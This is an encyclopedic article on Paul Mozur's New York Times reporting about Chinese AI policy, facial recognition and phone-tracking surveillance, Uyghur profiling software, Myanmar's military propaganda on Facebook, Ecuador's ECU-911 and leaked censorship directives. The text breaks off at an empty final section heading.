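# Paul Mozur's reporting on Chinese AI, surveillance and the US–China technology rivalry

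## Paul Mozur's career and early reporting, 2014 to 2018

Paul Mozur is an American journalist who writes for The New York Times about technology and state power, above all in China. He was an editorial assistant at the Far Eastern Economic Review, a Hong Kong magazine, and then a reporter for The Wall Street Journal in China and Taiwan. *Una red de espionaje empodera a la policía en China* (Portilla, 2020) includes a biographical note that says he has covered Asian technology for the Times since 2014. In 2020, after he reported on the early stages of the Covid outbreak, China expelled him along with correspondents from the Times and other outlets, and he moved to Taiwan. He became the paper's global technology correspondent in January 2023. *Mozur named global tech correspondent at NY Times* (Roush, 2023) reprints the staff memo in which the editors Ellen Pollock and Pui-Wing Tam announced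 the job. They wanted him to use his experience with leaked databases to help lead investigations of how governments use and abuse technology.

Mozur shared in the 2021 Pulitzer Prize for public service, which the Pulitzer Board gave to The New York Times as a whole for "courageous, prescient and sweeping coverage of the coronavirus pandemic" (The Pulitzer Prizes, *2021 Pulitzer Prizes*, 2021). He contributed work on how China censored news of the early outbreak. Much of the winning entry was unrelated to China, including video by an emergency-room doctor in Queens and interactive maps of intensive-care capacity (Poynter, 2021). He also belonged to two teams of finalists, which International Policy Digest lists as 2019, for reporting on misinformation on Facebook, and 2020, for coverage of the camps and surveillance that China used against Muslims. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* (2020) credits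 the 2020 entry to the staff of the Times without naming individuals.

### His kinds of evidence

Chinese police do not explain their surveillance systems to foreign reporters, so Mozur has had to rely on what officials and companies leave publicly visible and what insiders will tell him.

The most revealing material is data from the systems themselves. Some of it comes from leaks, and some from databases that police or their contractors put online without basic protection. A reporter can use such a database to establish that a system was running, what it recorded and about whom, but not what officers did with the records or whether other cities have similar systems. The entries also need careful reading, because a match is only the software's guess. Portilla's summary of a December 2019 article by Mozur and Aaron Krolik mentions a system that linked faces to phones with varying degrees of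 certainty.

Procurement documents, the notices in which police and other agencies describe what they want to buy, are easier to authenticate because the state publishes them. Police in Wuhan, for instance, asked for equipment that would collect the identity of every internet user in public places. Such notices are good evidence of intent, and often of budget, but poor evidence of results, because the supplier may deliver late or not at all, or the equipment may not work.

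Company advertising has the opposite bias to official secrecy, because vendors gain by exaggerating. In Frontline's *In the Age of AI* (2019), an American television documentary in which Mozur appears, the narrator relays a claim by Megvii, a Chinese facial recognition company, that its system identifies people in its database better than any human can. A reporter can cite such a claim as proof of what the company is selling, but would need a test to establish how accurate the system is.

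Mozur described to Frontline security expos full of screens on which computers read visitors' faces, something he had hardly seen two or three years earlier. He attributed much of the growth to government spending. These displays are strong evidence of a market, but weaker evidence of how well the products work on a street, because at a trade fair the vendor controls the lighting, the camera angle and the size of the database.

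Anonymous insiders can supply information that no database holds, such as who gave an order and why, but readers cannot question them and must trust the reporter's judgement of their access and motives. The two major stories below, on China's AI plan and on Myanmar's military, both relied on such sources. The surveillance stories are generally better supported where a procurement notice and a live database describe the same equipment, because each compensates for a weakness in the other.

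### How facial recognition works

Much of Mozur's later reporting concerns facial recognition software. The software takes a picture from a camera, usually one frame of video, finds the face, then crops and straightens it. A neural network, a program trained on a very large number of example photographs, converts the cropped face into a list of numbers, often several hundred. During training, the network learns to produce similar lists for two photographs of the same person and dissimilar lists for two different people. The software then compares the new list with those of stored faces.

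The software then measures the distance between the new list and every list in a database, such as one made from identity-card photographs. If the nearest stored face is within a threshold the operator has set, the system raises an alert with a name and a picture. An officer should then compare the two images before anyone acts. Wu Wenhao, a Megvii vice president, told Frontline that recognition took less than a tenth of a second on a mobile device.

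The match threshold matters more than the software's speed. A looser threshold catches more wanted people but also flags more people who aren't wanted, and the number of false matches grows with the size of the crowd and of the list. If a camera sees 10,000 people in a day and the software checks each of them against 1,000 wanted faces, it makes ten million comparisons. Even if only one comparison in 100,000 produces a false match, police get about 100 false alerts that day, and perhaps one real suspect. A person therefore needs to check the matches, but this is also the step an agency can most easily skip. Frontline showed a programme in Shenzhen that could fine jaywalkers instantly, which leaves little time for anyone to review the match.

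The same kind of network can also sort faces by type without identifying anyone. Megvii's software described the clothes of Frontline's director, who was not in its database, and guessed his age to within a few months. Mozur's best-known 2019 investigation was about software that sorts faces in this way, labeling them as Uyghur or not Uyghur.

### China's AI ambitions and internet rules in 2017

In 2017 Mozur was writing about Chinese AI mainly as a story of national ambition, which began with the board game Go. AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, had learned Go from records of human games and from its own play. In March 2016 it beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in Seoul. In May 2017 it played Ke Jie, the 19-year-old Chinese player who ranked first in the world, in the eastern town of Wuzhen. The Chinese Go Association and the sports bureau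 of Zhejiang province sponsored the event jointly with Google, according to Sixth Tone's *Ke Jie, Humanity's Last Hope, Loses to AlphaGo by Half a Point* (2017). Google had a business reason to take part, because it wanted to get back into the Chinese market. Reuters' *Google AI Just Beat a Chinese Master in the Ancient Game* (2017) noted that Chinese officials watched the first game alongside Eric Schmidt, then the executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet.

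Ke lost that game by half a point, the smallest possible margin, and then lost the other two. He was in tears afterwards and called the program "perfect, flawless, without any emotions", according to the South China Morning Post's *AlphaGo vanquishes world's top Go player, marking AI's superiority over human mind*.

Less than two months later, on July 20, 2017, China's cabinet, the State Council, published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The targets below come from DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017).

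| Year | Goal for Chinese AI | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with advanced levels worldwide | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies and applications | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | World-leading overall, and the world's primary AI innovation centre | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

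In 2017, the State Council conceded that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and that it had far too few top researchers. It also said openly that AI could track "group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner" and would play an irreplaceable part in keeping society stable. That passage foreshadowed the surveillance stories that followed.

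Mozur (2017), in *Beijing Wants A.I. to Be Made in China by 2030*, covered the plan for the Times when it came out. His main addition to the official text was an account of motive. According to Quartz's summary, two unnamed professors who had advised the government told the Times that the Go defeats had played a role in the plan's ambitions. In an earlier article that year, Mozur and John Markoff described China's ambitions as a mix of science fiction and the needs of an authoritarian state, "Philip K. Dick meets George Orwell," in a line that ImpactAlpha quoted.

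Two years later, Mozur made the argument more strongly and in his own voice. He told Frontline that the government had seen that AI was critical and that it could not have a foreign company "showing us up at our own game". He called this China's "Sputnik moment", after the 1957 Soviet satellite that shocked the United States into spending heavily on science. Kai-Fu Lee, a Beijing venture capitalist who once ran Google in China, uses the same phrase in his book, excerpted by Asia Society. His agreement is some evidence for the argument, since he watched the change from inside the industry, but he had also invested in Chinese AI companies, including Megvii, that stood to benefit from a national awakening.

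The dates rule out the simplest explanation, that the Wuzhen games prompted the plan. The last game was on May 27 and the plan carries a completion date of July 8, and six weeks is very little time to write a document that sets policy for industry, universities and the armed forces. If Go mattered, Lee Sedol's defeat the year before is the likelier cause. The government was also supporting AI before the Wuzhen games. The plan refers to an existing three-year AI programme, and Quartz noted that the government had agreed in February 2017 to fund a deep-learning laboratory led by the search company Baidu. New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018) pointed out that Chinese technology companies had been investing heavily well before the government set targets. This evidence is consistent with the professors' statement that the defeats played a role, but "woke up", the phrase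 Mozur used on television, is too strong.

The plan has succeeded early, at least in size. In March 2026 the industry minister, Li Lecheng, announced that China's core AI industry was worth more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026). That is three times the 2025 target and already above the 2030 target. It is not entirely clear, though, what officials are counting. In August an institute under Li's ministry gave the same total for the "AI industry", without the word "core", and attributed 55 percent of it to applications, according to Xinhua's *China's AI industry tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025, up 40 pct* (2026). The total also doesn't show whether China leads the world in AI technology, which was the plan's larger ambition.

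Mozur also covered China's tightening control of the internet that summer. The Cybersecurity Law, in force from June 1, 2017, required operators of critical systems to keep personal and other important data on servers inside the country. In July he reported with Daisuke Wakabayashi and Nick Wingfield that Apple would open its first Chinese data centre, in Guizhou province, to comply with the law. At the end of the month he reported that Apple had removed several VPN apps from its Chinese app store. These apps let users get around censorship by sending encrypted traffic through a server abroad. Apple said it removed them because a separate rule required VPN providers to have a government licence. Because iPhone owners in China could ordinarily install apps only from Apple's store, the government could cut off their access to VPN apps by pressuring Apple alone.

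### The Myanmar military on Facebook

Mozur's largest story of 2018 was about Myanmar. The country's army had driven some 700,000 Rohingya, members of a mostly Muslim minority, from their homes since the previous year, and a United Nations fact-finding mission put the death toll at more than 10,000. Facebook was already known to be full of hatred against the Rohingya. On October 15, Mozur reported that members of the military had been organising much of it. In a passage quoted in The World's *Facebook in Myanmar* (2018), he called them "the prime operatives behind a systematic campaign" that went back half a decade.

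The method needed more patience than technical skill. *Facebook's Role in the Genocide in Myanmar* (Douek, 2018) recounts the finding that military personnel set up pages and accounts with no visible link to the army and built large followings for them. The pages posed as fan pages for pop stars and national heroes, or as sources of beauty tips and light entertainment; one was called "Beauty and Classic". Once they had an audience, the operators flooded it with false news and anti-Rohingya propaganda to make people feel threatened and look to the army for protection. As many as 700 people worked on the operation in shifts, using psychological warfare techniques that officers had learned in Russia.

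Mozur's sources were former military officials, researchers and civilian officials in Myanmar, according to The Forward's *Facebook Campaigns Are Inciting Genocide In Myanmar*. The figure of 700 comes only from his reporting. Facebook, which could examine the accounts directly, provided separate support for the core of the story. On the day of publication, it removed 13 pages and 10 accounts, with about 1.35 million followers, after concluding that they were linked to the military. Facebook (2018) thanked the Times for sharing its findings.

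Facebook had already acted on August 28, when it banned 20 people and organisations, including the commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing, and took down 46 pages and 12 accounts that covertly pushed the military's messages. Douek's remark that the company acted only after the Times notified it is therefore too harsh for the whole campaign, though it is fair for the October pages. On December 18 Facebook removed another 425 pages, 17 groups and 135 Facebook accounts. Inquirer's *Facebook purges more Myanmar accounts for misrepresentation* called this the biggest purge yet. It was the biggest by number of pages, but those pages had about 2.5 million followers, compared with almost 12 million for everything Facebook removed in August.

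The October findings changed the argument about Facebook's responsibility. Critics had mostly described a negligent company that let hatred spread on its own. Douek thought that account needed updating, because a covert state operation calls for a different response than a flaw in the platform's design. She still faulted Facebook. It had promised 100 Burmese-speaking moderators by the end of the year, while the military's team may have been seven times as large. Its automated tools also handled Burmese poorly. Reuters had found that the site translated a Burmese post calling for the killing of Muslims into English as a remark about a rainbow.

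It is harder to establish how much of the violence the campaign caused. Mozur wrote on Twitter that researchers traced two-thirds of the hate speech on Facebook in Myanmar to the military. Douek objects that nobody can know how much of the remaining third ordinary users would have written without the army's encouragement. The United Nations mission had no doubt that hate speech contributed significantly to the tension, and asked for an independent study of how far Facebook posts had led to discrimination and violence.

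## Investigations of China's surveillance system, 2018 and 2019

Three months before the Myanmar story, Mozur (2018) published *Inside China's Dystopian Dreams*, a long account of how Chinese police were using AI. It opens with their successes, describing how they caught a heroin smuggler at a railway station in Zhengzhou, two dozen suspects at a beer festival in Qingdao, and a murder suspect who had stopped to buy food in Wuhu. But Mozur also found that much of the equipment worked badly.

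At a crossing in Xiangyang, police had put up cameras and a large outdoor screen that showed jaywalkers' photographs, names and identity numbers. Officials told Mozur that people still sifted through the images and matched them to names, though the system looked automatic. The screen often showed offenders from weeks before, they said, but the authorities had recently cut the delay to five or six days. The Zhengzhou police had facial recognition glasses, but these worked only if the target stood still for several seconds, so officers used them mostly to check for fake identity papers.

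The national police watch list was also too long for the software of the time to handle. A technology executive who worked closely with the government told Mozur that it held 20 million to 30 million people, including suspected terrorists, drug traffickers and political activists. Even at one false match per 100,000 comparisons, checking a single passer-by against 20 million faces would produce about 200 wrong names.

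Mozur argued that the technology could control people even when it failed. Shan Jun, the deputy police chief at the Zhengzhou station, told him that officers had brought out the glasses while questioning the heroin smuggler and said that the glasses would reveal everything. The man confessed. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank in Washington, compared this to a panopticon, a prison whose inmates behave because they can never tell whether a guard is watching. The article's evidence for this is thin, though. Jaywalking fell in Xiangyang, but showing people's names to their neighbours on a screen is a real punishment, even when it comes late, and doesn't depend on a mistaken belief about cameras.

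Stronger evidence that the systems suppress dissent came later, from the economists David Yang and Noam Yuchtman. They presented it at a Washington event where Mozur was also a panellist, transcribed as CSIS's *The AI-Surveillance Symbiosis in China* (2022). They compared about 10,000 AI contracts from local police with about 10,000 episodes of unrest since 2014, and found that police bought substantially more AI in the quarter after unrest. They then used the weather to test whether these purchases reduced protests. Fine days usually bring more protests, but this effect was much weaker where police had already bought a lot of AI. Purchases by other government agencies didn't weaken it. The test can't separate the effect of software identifying protesters from the effect of people fearing it, and the same police forces were also buying better cameras.

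### The Kashgar platform

Surveillance was most intense in Xinjiang, the western region that is home to most Uyghurs, a largely Muslim, Turkic-speaking people. In a May 2019 article reprinted by The Pulitzer Prizes, Chris Buckley and Mozur described a police platform in the city of Kashgar that the China Electronics Technology Corporation, a state defence manufacturer, had built. At a trade fair in late 2017, a technician showed how the police could look up a woman stopped at a checkpoint and see her address, family ties and recent visits to a hotel and an internet cafe.

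The platform drew on 68 billion records. That is more than 90,000 for each of Kashgar's 720,000 people, so the system must have been logging very small events, or events from a much wider area. Buckley and Mozur compared the figure with the 19 million records in an FBI background-check system, but the comparison is not very useful because the FBI system doesn't log people's daily movements. They also reported that the databases were not fully integrated and that the system still relied on hundreds of thousands of police officers, officials and neighbourhood monitors to collect and enter data.

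Besides the sales demonstration, the article drew on the phone app that officers used to enter data into the platform. Human Rights Watch had obtained the app, and the Times also examined it. The app let officers flag people who had stopped using a smartphone or begun to avoid using their own front door.

### Software that labels Uyghurs

*One Month, 500,000 Face Scans*, published on April 14, 2019, showed that police far outside Xinjiang were using software to pick out Uyghurs by their faces. Experts told Mozur it was the first known case of a government deliberately using AI for racial profiling. He drew on police databases, procurement documents, company advertising and interviews with five people with direct knowledge of the systems, who stayed anonymous because they feared retribution. The Pulitzer Prizes also reprints this article.

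The procurement documents show that almost two dozen police departments in 16 provinces and regions had sought the technology since 2018. Police in Shaanxi wanted cameras that could "identify Uighur/non-Uighur attributes". A document from Hebei described how the software should alert police when several Uyghurs booked the same flight. Some departments and companies called the practice "minority identification". Three of the insiders said the term was a euphemism, because the tool searched only for Uyghurs.

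The software is a classifier that sorts faces by type. Engineers collect thousands of photographs and label each one Uyghur or not Uyghur. A neural network predicts the label for each photograph, and a training program adjusts the network's internal numbers whenever the prediction is wrong, until most predictions are right. The network can then score new faces, and the software turns each score into a yes or a no. People have to choose the category and supply the labels, and in China the police and their suppliers had chosen to detect ethnicity. American debate at the time, by contrast, was mostly about accidental bias, such as software that made more mistakes with darker skin.

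Mozur named Yitu, Megvii, SenseTime and CloudWalk as four start-ups behind the software. On its website, CloudWalk described a system that would alert police if one Uyghur lived in a neighbourhood and six appeared within 20 days. CloudWalk and Yitu did not respond to him. SenseTime said its "relevant teams" were not aware of anyone using its technology for profiling. Megvii said it focused on "commercial not political solutions", although another source told Mozur that the company had warned employees about discussing ethnic targeting in public. A fifth company, the camera maker Hikvision, had offered a minority recognition function and began phasing it out in 2018, according to one insider. In October 2019 the United States blacklisted four of the five.

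The most direct evidence was a database that Yitu's software had generated for police in Sanmenxia, a city in central China. Over about a month from mid-February 2019, cameras there tried to identify residents more than 500,000 times. Each record had tags for traits such as sex and sunglasses. One tag, "rec_uygur", returned a 1 if the software classified the person as Uyghur, which it did 2,834 times.

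Nobody outside the police knows how many of those 2,834 guesses were right. Software with a high accuracy rate can still be wrong in most of the cases it flags, as a hypothetical example shows. One county in Guizhou province asked for software that could recognise Uyghurs in identification photographs with better than 97 percent accuracy. If a system misses 3 percent of Uyghurs and wrongly flags 3 percent of everyone else, and one scan in 1,000 is of a Uyghur, then in 500,000 scans it will correctly flag 485 of the 500 scans of Uyghurs and wrongly flag 14,985 of the 499,500 scans of other people. Only about one flag in 32 will be correct, even though the system is 97 percent accurate overall.

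That hypothetical system flags 3.1 percent of scans, while the Sanmenxia software flagged about 0.6 percent. If most of the attempts captured a usable face, the software can't have been flagging 3 percent of non-Uyghurs, because its error rate was only about 0.6 percent even if every flag was a mistake. But most of its flags could still have been wrong. If one scan in 1,000 was of a Uyghur, as in the hypothetical, at most about 500 flags were right and more than four in five were wrong. If the share was one in 200, most could have been right. The total also isn't the number of people flagged, since one person who walks past the same camera every day can account for dozens of flags.

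The database shows that the software was scanning everyone who passed in an ordinary city and storing pictures so that police could check its results. It does not record what officers did next.

### Matching faces to phones

Facial recognition often fails when a camera catches a face at an angle or in bad light. In December 2019, *A Surveillance Net Blankets China’s Cities, Giving Police Vast Powers* (Mozur and Krolik, 2019) described how police were getting round this by tracking phones as well as faces. Police in Zhengzhou had installed four cameras and two white boxes at the gates of a shabby apartment complex. The boxes were IMSI catchers, which police in the West also use. These imitate a mobile phone mast so that nearby phones send them their identification codes.

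A single sighting is weak evidence of which phone belongs to which face, because dozens of phones may pass the gate at the same time, so the system relied on repeated sightings. Suppose a woman walks in on Monday while the box detects 40 phones, and again on Tuesday, when it also detects 40. If only one phone is on both lists, it is probably hers. Each further coincidence strengthens the evidence.

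Over four days in April, the boxes recorded more than 67,000 phones. The cameras took more than 23,000 images, from which the software extracted about 8,700 different faces. It matched about 3,000 phones to faces, with varying confidence. That is fewer than one phone in 20, which may be because the boxes also picked up phones in passing traffic.

The trackers also let local police collect data without asking the state-run phone companies, which had often been reluctant to share it. Police in the city of Zigong bought 156 sets of similar equipment, and the Times counted 37 permanent phone trackers in one square kilometre of Kashgar. The reporters wrote that it was "not clear how well police are using their new capabilities". After the Times questioned surveillance companies in November, a construction crew removed the equipment from the Zhengzhou complex without saying why.

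### ECU-911 in Ecuador

Mozur also reported on the technology outside mainland China. In July 2019, he said in PBS News Hour's *Biometric data becomes new weapon in Hong Kong protests* that "the face has become weaponized", as police and protesters in Hong Kong were each using pictures to identify the other side.

His main story about surveillance exports, written in April 2019 with Jonah Kessel and Melissa Chan, was about ECU-911, Ecuador's network for emergency calls and street cameras. CEIEC, a Chinese state company, built it for President Rafael Correa's government, and a Chinese state bank lent the money. *In a Secret Bunker in the Andes, a Wall That Was Really a Window*, Kessel's account in The New York Times, describes how the three made their main discovery. They had gone to a bunker outside Quito to interview the head of Senain, the intelligence agency. While trying to improve the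 lighting, Kessel pushed a dimmer switch, and the wall behind the intelligence chief turned transparent. On the other side, officers were watching screens, some of which showed ECU-911 feeds that the agency had claimed it could not see.

This proved that the spies had access in 2019, but not that they had used the cameras against Correa's opponents. For evidence of such use, the reporters relied on activists and critics such as Mario Pazmiño, a former military intelligence chief. He described a "direct collaboration" between ECU-911 and Senain in testimony that Ecuador Times repeated. The reporters also found that the system had too few cameras and staff to work well, and reported that Venezuela, Bolivia and Angola had bought copies, according to TechNode's *China faces criticism for surveillance systems sold to Ecuador* (2019).

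The most detailed criticism of Mozur's surveillance reporting is about this article. Álvarez-Velasco and Vila-Seoane (2023), in *La cooperación entre Ecuador y China en tecnologías de seguridad*, call it biased because it did not consult people from Correa's government, it ignored local demand, and intelligence officials deny using ECU-911 to spy on citizens.

Their second point, that Ecuador was not a passive customer, is the strongest. An Ecuadorian commission began studying foreign systems in 2008 and looked at Britain, Spain, the United States, Argentina and Brazil as well as China. Officials copied British practice for the cameras and American practice for the emergency line, and British police specialists trained some of the operators. However, most of this comes from interviews with people who ran or oversaw the project and had reason to defend it.

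The other two points are weaker. Correa's side deserved a hearing, and his successor, Lenín Moreno, had a motive to make him look bad, but the feeds in the bunker embarrassed Moreno's own intelligence service. As for the denial, the official whom Álvarez-Velasco and Vila-Seoane interviewed conceded the article's main finding, that the agency had access to the footage, and said only that it rarely used it. They also argue that critical coverage helped end the partnership with CEIEC. Yet by their own account, Ecuador let the company's support contract lapse in January 2019, three months before the article appeared, because it thought the price unreasonable.

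China's role mattered most in the financing. The loan was offered on condition that CEIEC did the work. Autonomia Digital's *The Impact of China's Digital Security Model in Ecuador* (2026) adds that Ecuador had defaulted on its debts in 2008 and had few other lenders. Ecuador then depended on CEIEC for software and repairs, which became harder to arrange after the United States sanctioned the company in 2020. Chinese credit largely settled who would build the system, but Ecuadorian officials had wanted one, and Ecuador's own agencies decided who could watch the feeds. The Times headline, "Made in China, Exported to the World: The Surveillance State", leaves out Ecuador's role.

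Whether this holds elsewhere is less clear. *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* lists the Ecuador article among works behind a consensus that China exports "digital authoritarianism", and objects that "virtually no quantitative evidence" informs the debate. Yang told the CSIS audience that China accounted for about half of the world's trade deals in facial recognition AI, and that its buyers were disproportionately autocracies and weak democracies. But Vila Seoane and Álvarez Velasco, in *The Chinese Surveillance State in Latin America*, studied projects in Argentina and Ecuador and concluded that governments bought Chinese equipment because it was cheaper, regardless of their politics. Both findings could be true, since poorer countries care more about price and are less likely to be stable democracies.

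### Whether Western coverage exaggerates

A broader complaint is that Western journalists mistake Chinese plans and sales talk for working systems. The best-known error is the claim, made in many reports, that China has a national social credit system in which AI gives every citizen a score. Jeremy Daum, a legal scholar at Yale who translates Chinese regulations, has argued since 2017 that such reports conflate government blacklists, largely of people who defy court orders to pay; points schemes in some cities; and a private company's credit rating. *How China’s Government Is Using AI on Its Uighur Muslim Population* (Taddonio, 2019) contains a milder version of the error. It refers to pilot projects that "use AI" to give people a score, but the real pilots mostly used officials' ordinary records. The article was written to accompany Frontline's *In the Age of AI*, in which Mozur is interviewed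 about other matters.

Mozur's four articles on policing in China avoid this mistake and never mention a citizen score. They describe screens that name debtors and police blacklists that can include people who skip a debt payment, which is much closer to Daum's account. They also contain many caveats. In 2018 Mozur wrote that China's "ambitions outstrip its abilities" and called the system a "digital patchwork". The face-scan article reports that in 2017 Yitu was promoting a success rate of one in three when police responded to its alarms at a train station.

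The charge has some force against the headlines and opening paragraphs. The article headlined "A Surveillance Net Blankets China's Cities" explains that the build-out "has only just begun". The Independent ran the same text as Mozur (2019), in *China moves towards ‘digital totalitarian state’ as surveillance technology continues to advance*, and put the words "China wants to rate its citizens" above it, so the presentation brought in social credit after all. Similarly, the first sentence of the 2018 article describes an officer in facial recognition glasses spotting the heroin smuggler, but the article doesn't mention until near the end that the glasses need a target who stands still.

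The article's comparison of camera numbers is also misleading. It says China had an estimated 200 million surveillance cameras, "four times as many as the United States", but China also had more than four times as many people, so the two countries had about the same number of cameras per person. China differed in what the police could connect the cameras to and how little the courts could do about it, neither of which a camera count measures.

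Josh Chin and Liza Lin, reporters at The Wall Street Journal, are concerned instead that the usual picture is incomplete. According to KQED's *Surveillance State*, Americans mostly see Chinese surveillance through a "dystopian lens", with good reason in Xinjiang, but the two reporters' book also asks why people might find it attractive. Mozur interviewed some people who did. The manager of the Zhengzhou complex was glad of the cameras because the police had stopped bothering him for help. At Shijiachi, a complex in eastern China where face scanners had replaced key cards, Mozur and Krolik found that someone had propped the doors open with bits of wire and plywood.

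## Documents, censorship and predictive policing, 2019 to 2023

On October 7, 2019, the US Commerce Department added 28 Chinese organisations to its Entity List, which bars American companies from selling technology to listed foreign organisations without a government licence. Ana Swanson and Mozur reported in The New York Times' *U.S. Blacklists 28 Chinese Entities Over Abuses in Xinjiang* (2019) that the additions were Xinjiang's police headquarters, 19 bodies under it, and eight companies, including SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu and Hikvision. The department accused all 28 of involvement in "mass arbitrary detention and high-technology surveillance".

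The law professor Julian Ku told Mozur and Edward Wong that, as far as he knew, the department had never before explicitly cited human rights as a reason for export controls. The law firm Baker McKenzie also thought this was probably the first such case. Mozur's April article on software that labels Uyghurs had named those four companies and may have strengthened the case against them. But it can't have started the process, because American officials had been arguing for more than a year about how to punish China, with trade negotiators urging caution.

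Mozur and Wong expected little immediate effect, since many of the companies had stockpiled parts. They thought the damage to the companies' reputations might matter more, by limiting sales and recruitment abroad. The listing didn't end ethnic profiling. Hikvision claimed in July 2022 that it had stopped fitting cameras with software that identifies minorities, but The China Project's *Hikvision still sells Uyghur-tracking surveillance cameras, and they use NVIDIA chips* (2023) reported that the claim was false.

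### American chips in Urumqi

A year after the blacklisting, *How China's Intrusive Surveillance Runs On US AI Technology* (Mozur and Clark, 2020) described a computing centre in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, that had run on Intel and Nvidia chips since it opened in 2016. Both companies had sold their chips to Sugon, a Chinese computer maker that supplies the army and police as well as ordinary businesses.

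Sugon said that by 2018 the centre could connect to 10,000 video feeds and analyse 1,000 of them at once. Nvidia's graphics chips suit this work because they perform thousands of simple calculations simultaneously. Mozur and Clark wrote that the machines could watch more footage in a day than one person could in a year. If Sugon's figure is right, that was an understatement, because 1,000 feeds produce 24,000 hours of video a day and a year has only 8,760 hours.

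Sugon had boasted that the centre moved the police to "before-the-fact predictive policing". It told the Times that the systems had been meant for tasks such as tracking licence plates, had proved ineffective and were now used for other work. Two months before the article appeared, Chinese state media were still describing the complex as a video-processing centre.

Intel and Nvidia said they had been unaware of any misuse. But Nvidia did know about the surveillance. About five years earlier, its marketing in China had praised the centre's "high capacity video surveillance application". Nvidia told the reporters that this was then a normal part of selling technology to cities. That is a reasonable defence for 2015, before reports of abuses in Xinjiang were widespread. It is weaker for the newer chips that helped the centre's computer rank 135th among the world's fastest in November 2019, though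 Sugon may have bought those some time earlier. Mozur and Clark found no evidence that any of the sales broke the law.

The case also showed how little a blacklist can control. In April 2020 a police bureau in Kizilsu, in western Xinjiang, bought a computing platform with Intel chips even though the bureau was on the Entity List. ChinaFile, an online magazine published by the Asia Society, has pointed out that Chinese police usually buy equipment through contractors. A manufacturer may therefore never deal with the final user. Cheaper chips are also good enough for much of this work, since recognising a face takes far less computing power than training a large AI model. C4ADS (2026), a research group in Washington, found a 2024 contract for tracking students at vocational schools in the Uyghur region that specified American processors and graphics cards. All were below the performance threshold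 of the later chip controls.

In September 2025, a much longer Associated Press investigation of the broader story found that Intel, Nvidia, Oracle, Microsoft and others had knowingly sold technology or services to Chinese police or surveillance companies, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Four lawyers told the AP that such sales could have violated at least the spirit of American export law, which the companies denied. Fortune (2025) carried Nvidia's reply that it did not work with police in China. The investigation won the 2026 Pulitzer Prize for international reporting, according to Axios' *Who won the 2026 Pulitzer awards for journalism* (2026).

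### Health codes

Police watch lists covered millions of people, but during the pandemic the authorities wanted to track everyone. *In coronavirus fight, China gives citizens a color code, with red flags* (Mozur, Zhong and Krolik, 2020) examined the Alipay Health Code, which the city of Hangzhou had introduced in February 2020 with Ant Financial, a sister company of the online retailer Alibaba. Users filled in a form in Ant's payment app and received a coloured QR code. Green meant free movement, yellow could mean seven days at home, and red meant two weeks of quarantine.

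Officials said people could get a yellow or red code because of contact with an infected person, a visit to a virus hot spot or reported symptoms, but they did not publish the full rules. Leon Lei, 29, saw his code turn red the day before he was due to travel back to work in Hangzhou, and he never learned why. In Zhejiang province, where more than 50 million people had signed up, 1.8 percent of codes were yellow or red, which meant restrictions for about 900,000 people.

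The reporters also analysed the program and found that as soon as a user gave it access to personal data, a function named "reportInfoAndLocationToPolice" sent the person's location, city and an identifying number to a server. Each later scan of the code at a checkpoint also appeared to send a location. This kind of analysis cannot show who reads the data after it leaves the phone, but the function's name is strong evidence that the programmers intended the data for the police. State media had also described the police as a crucial partner in developing the system. Ant said that it required outside developers to get users' consent, and that government departments set the rules and controlled the data.

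Mozur went further in a Twitter post quoted by Business Insider, writing that the codes, checkpoints and phone searches "all smack of policies carried out in Xinjiang". The article warned that the system could become a lasting form of social control.

In April 2022, four rural banks in Henan province blocked withdrawals, and customers began travelling to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to protest. In June, officials there tried to stop them by turning 1,317 depositors' health codes red. Zhang's *China officials who abused health codes to stop bank protests punished* reports that 446 of these depositors were already in the city and 871 were elsewhere. The local Communist Party's disciplinary body punished five officials and said that two of them had made the decision "without authorization". It did not explain how the officials got the banks' customer details, according to Sixth Tone's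 *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga*. Within three weeks of the punishments, depositors were again reporting red codes.

The warning about misuse was therefore right, although the misuse required only a few officials with access to the system and a list of names, not the data flow that the Times had found in the app. China dropped most health-code checks in December 2022, along with the rest of its zero-Covid policy.

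### What the censors ordered

In December 2020 the Times and the non-profit newsroom ProPublica described how China had managed online news of the coronavirus outbreak. Raymond Zhong, Mozur, Aaron Krolik and Jeff Kao used more than 3,200 directives and 1,800 memos and other files that a hacker group had taken from the Hangzhou offices of China's internet regulator. The reporters confirmed that many were authentic, and a website that tracks Chinese censorship had obtained some separately.

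In the first week of January 2020, the regulator told news sites to use only government material and not to compare the new virus with SARS, the deadly disease that broke out in China in 2002. Later directives banned "lockdown" from coverage of travel restrictions, and "incurable" and "fatal" from headlines. The censors faced their hardest test on February 7, when news spread that Li Wenliang, a Wuhan doctor whom police had threatened for warning about the virus, had died of Covid. The regulator told news sites not to send phone alerts about his death and social platforms to gradually remove his name from trending topics, presumably so that fewer people would notice.

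It also used paid commenters, telling them to hide their identity and be "sleek and silent in achieving results". The leak included software from a company named Urun that managed this work much like a delivery app. A manager assigned a task, the commenter posted from a personal account and uploaded a screenshot as proof, and the software calculated the pay. In Guangzhou, an original post of more than 400 characters earned $25, flagging a negative comment earned 40 cents, and a repost earned one cent.

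The directives are unusually good evidence of what officials wanted hidden, but the claims of success are weak evidence that the effort worked, because they came from workers reporting to their superiors. One district, for example, credited its commenters with "effectively eliminating city residents' panic". The files also start too late to show when censorship began. *Censored Contagion*, a 2020 study by the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, found that the live-streaming platform YY was already blocking terms about the outbreak on December 31, 2019.

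### A hundred thousand procurement documents

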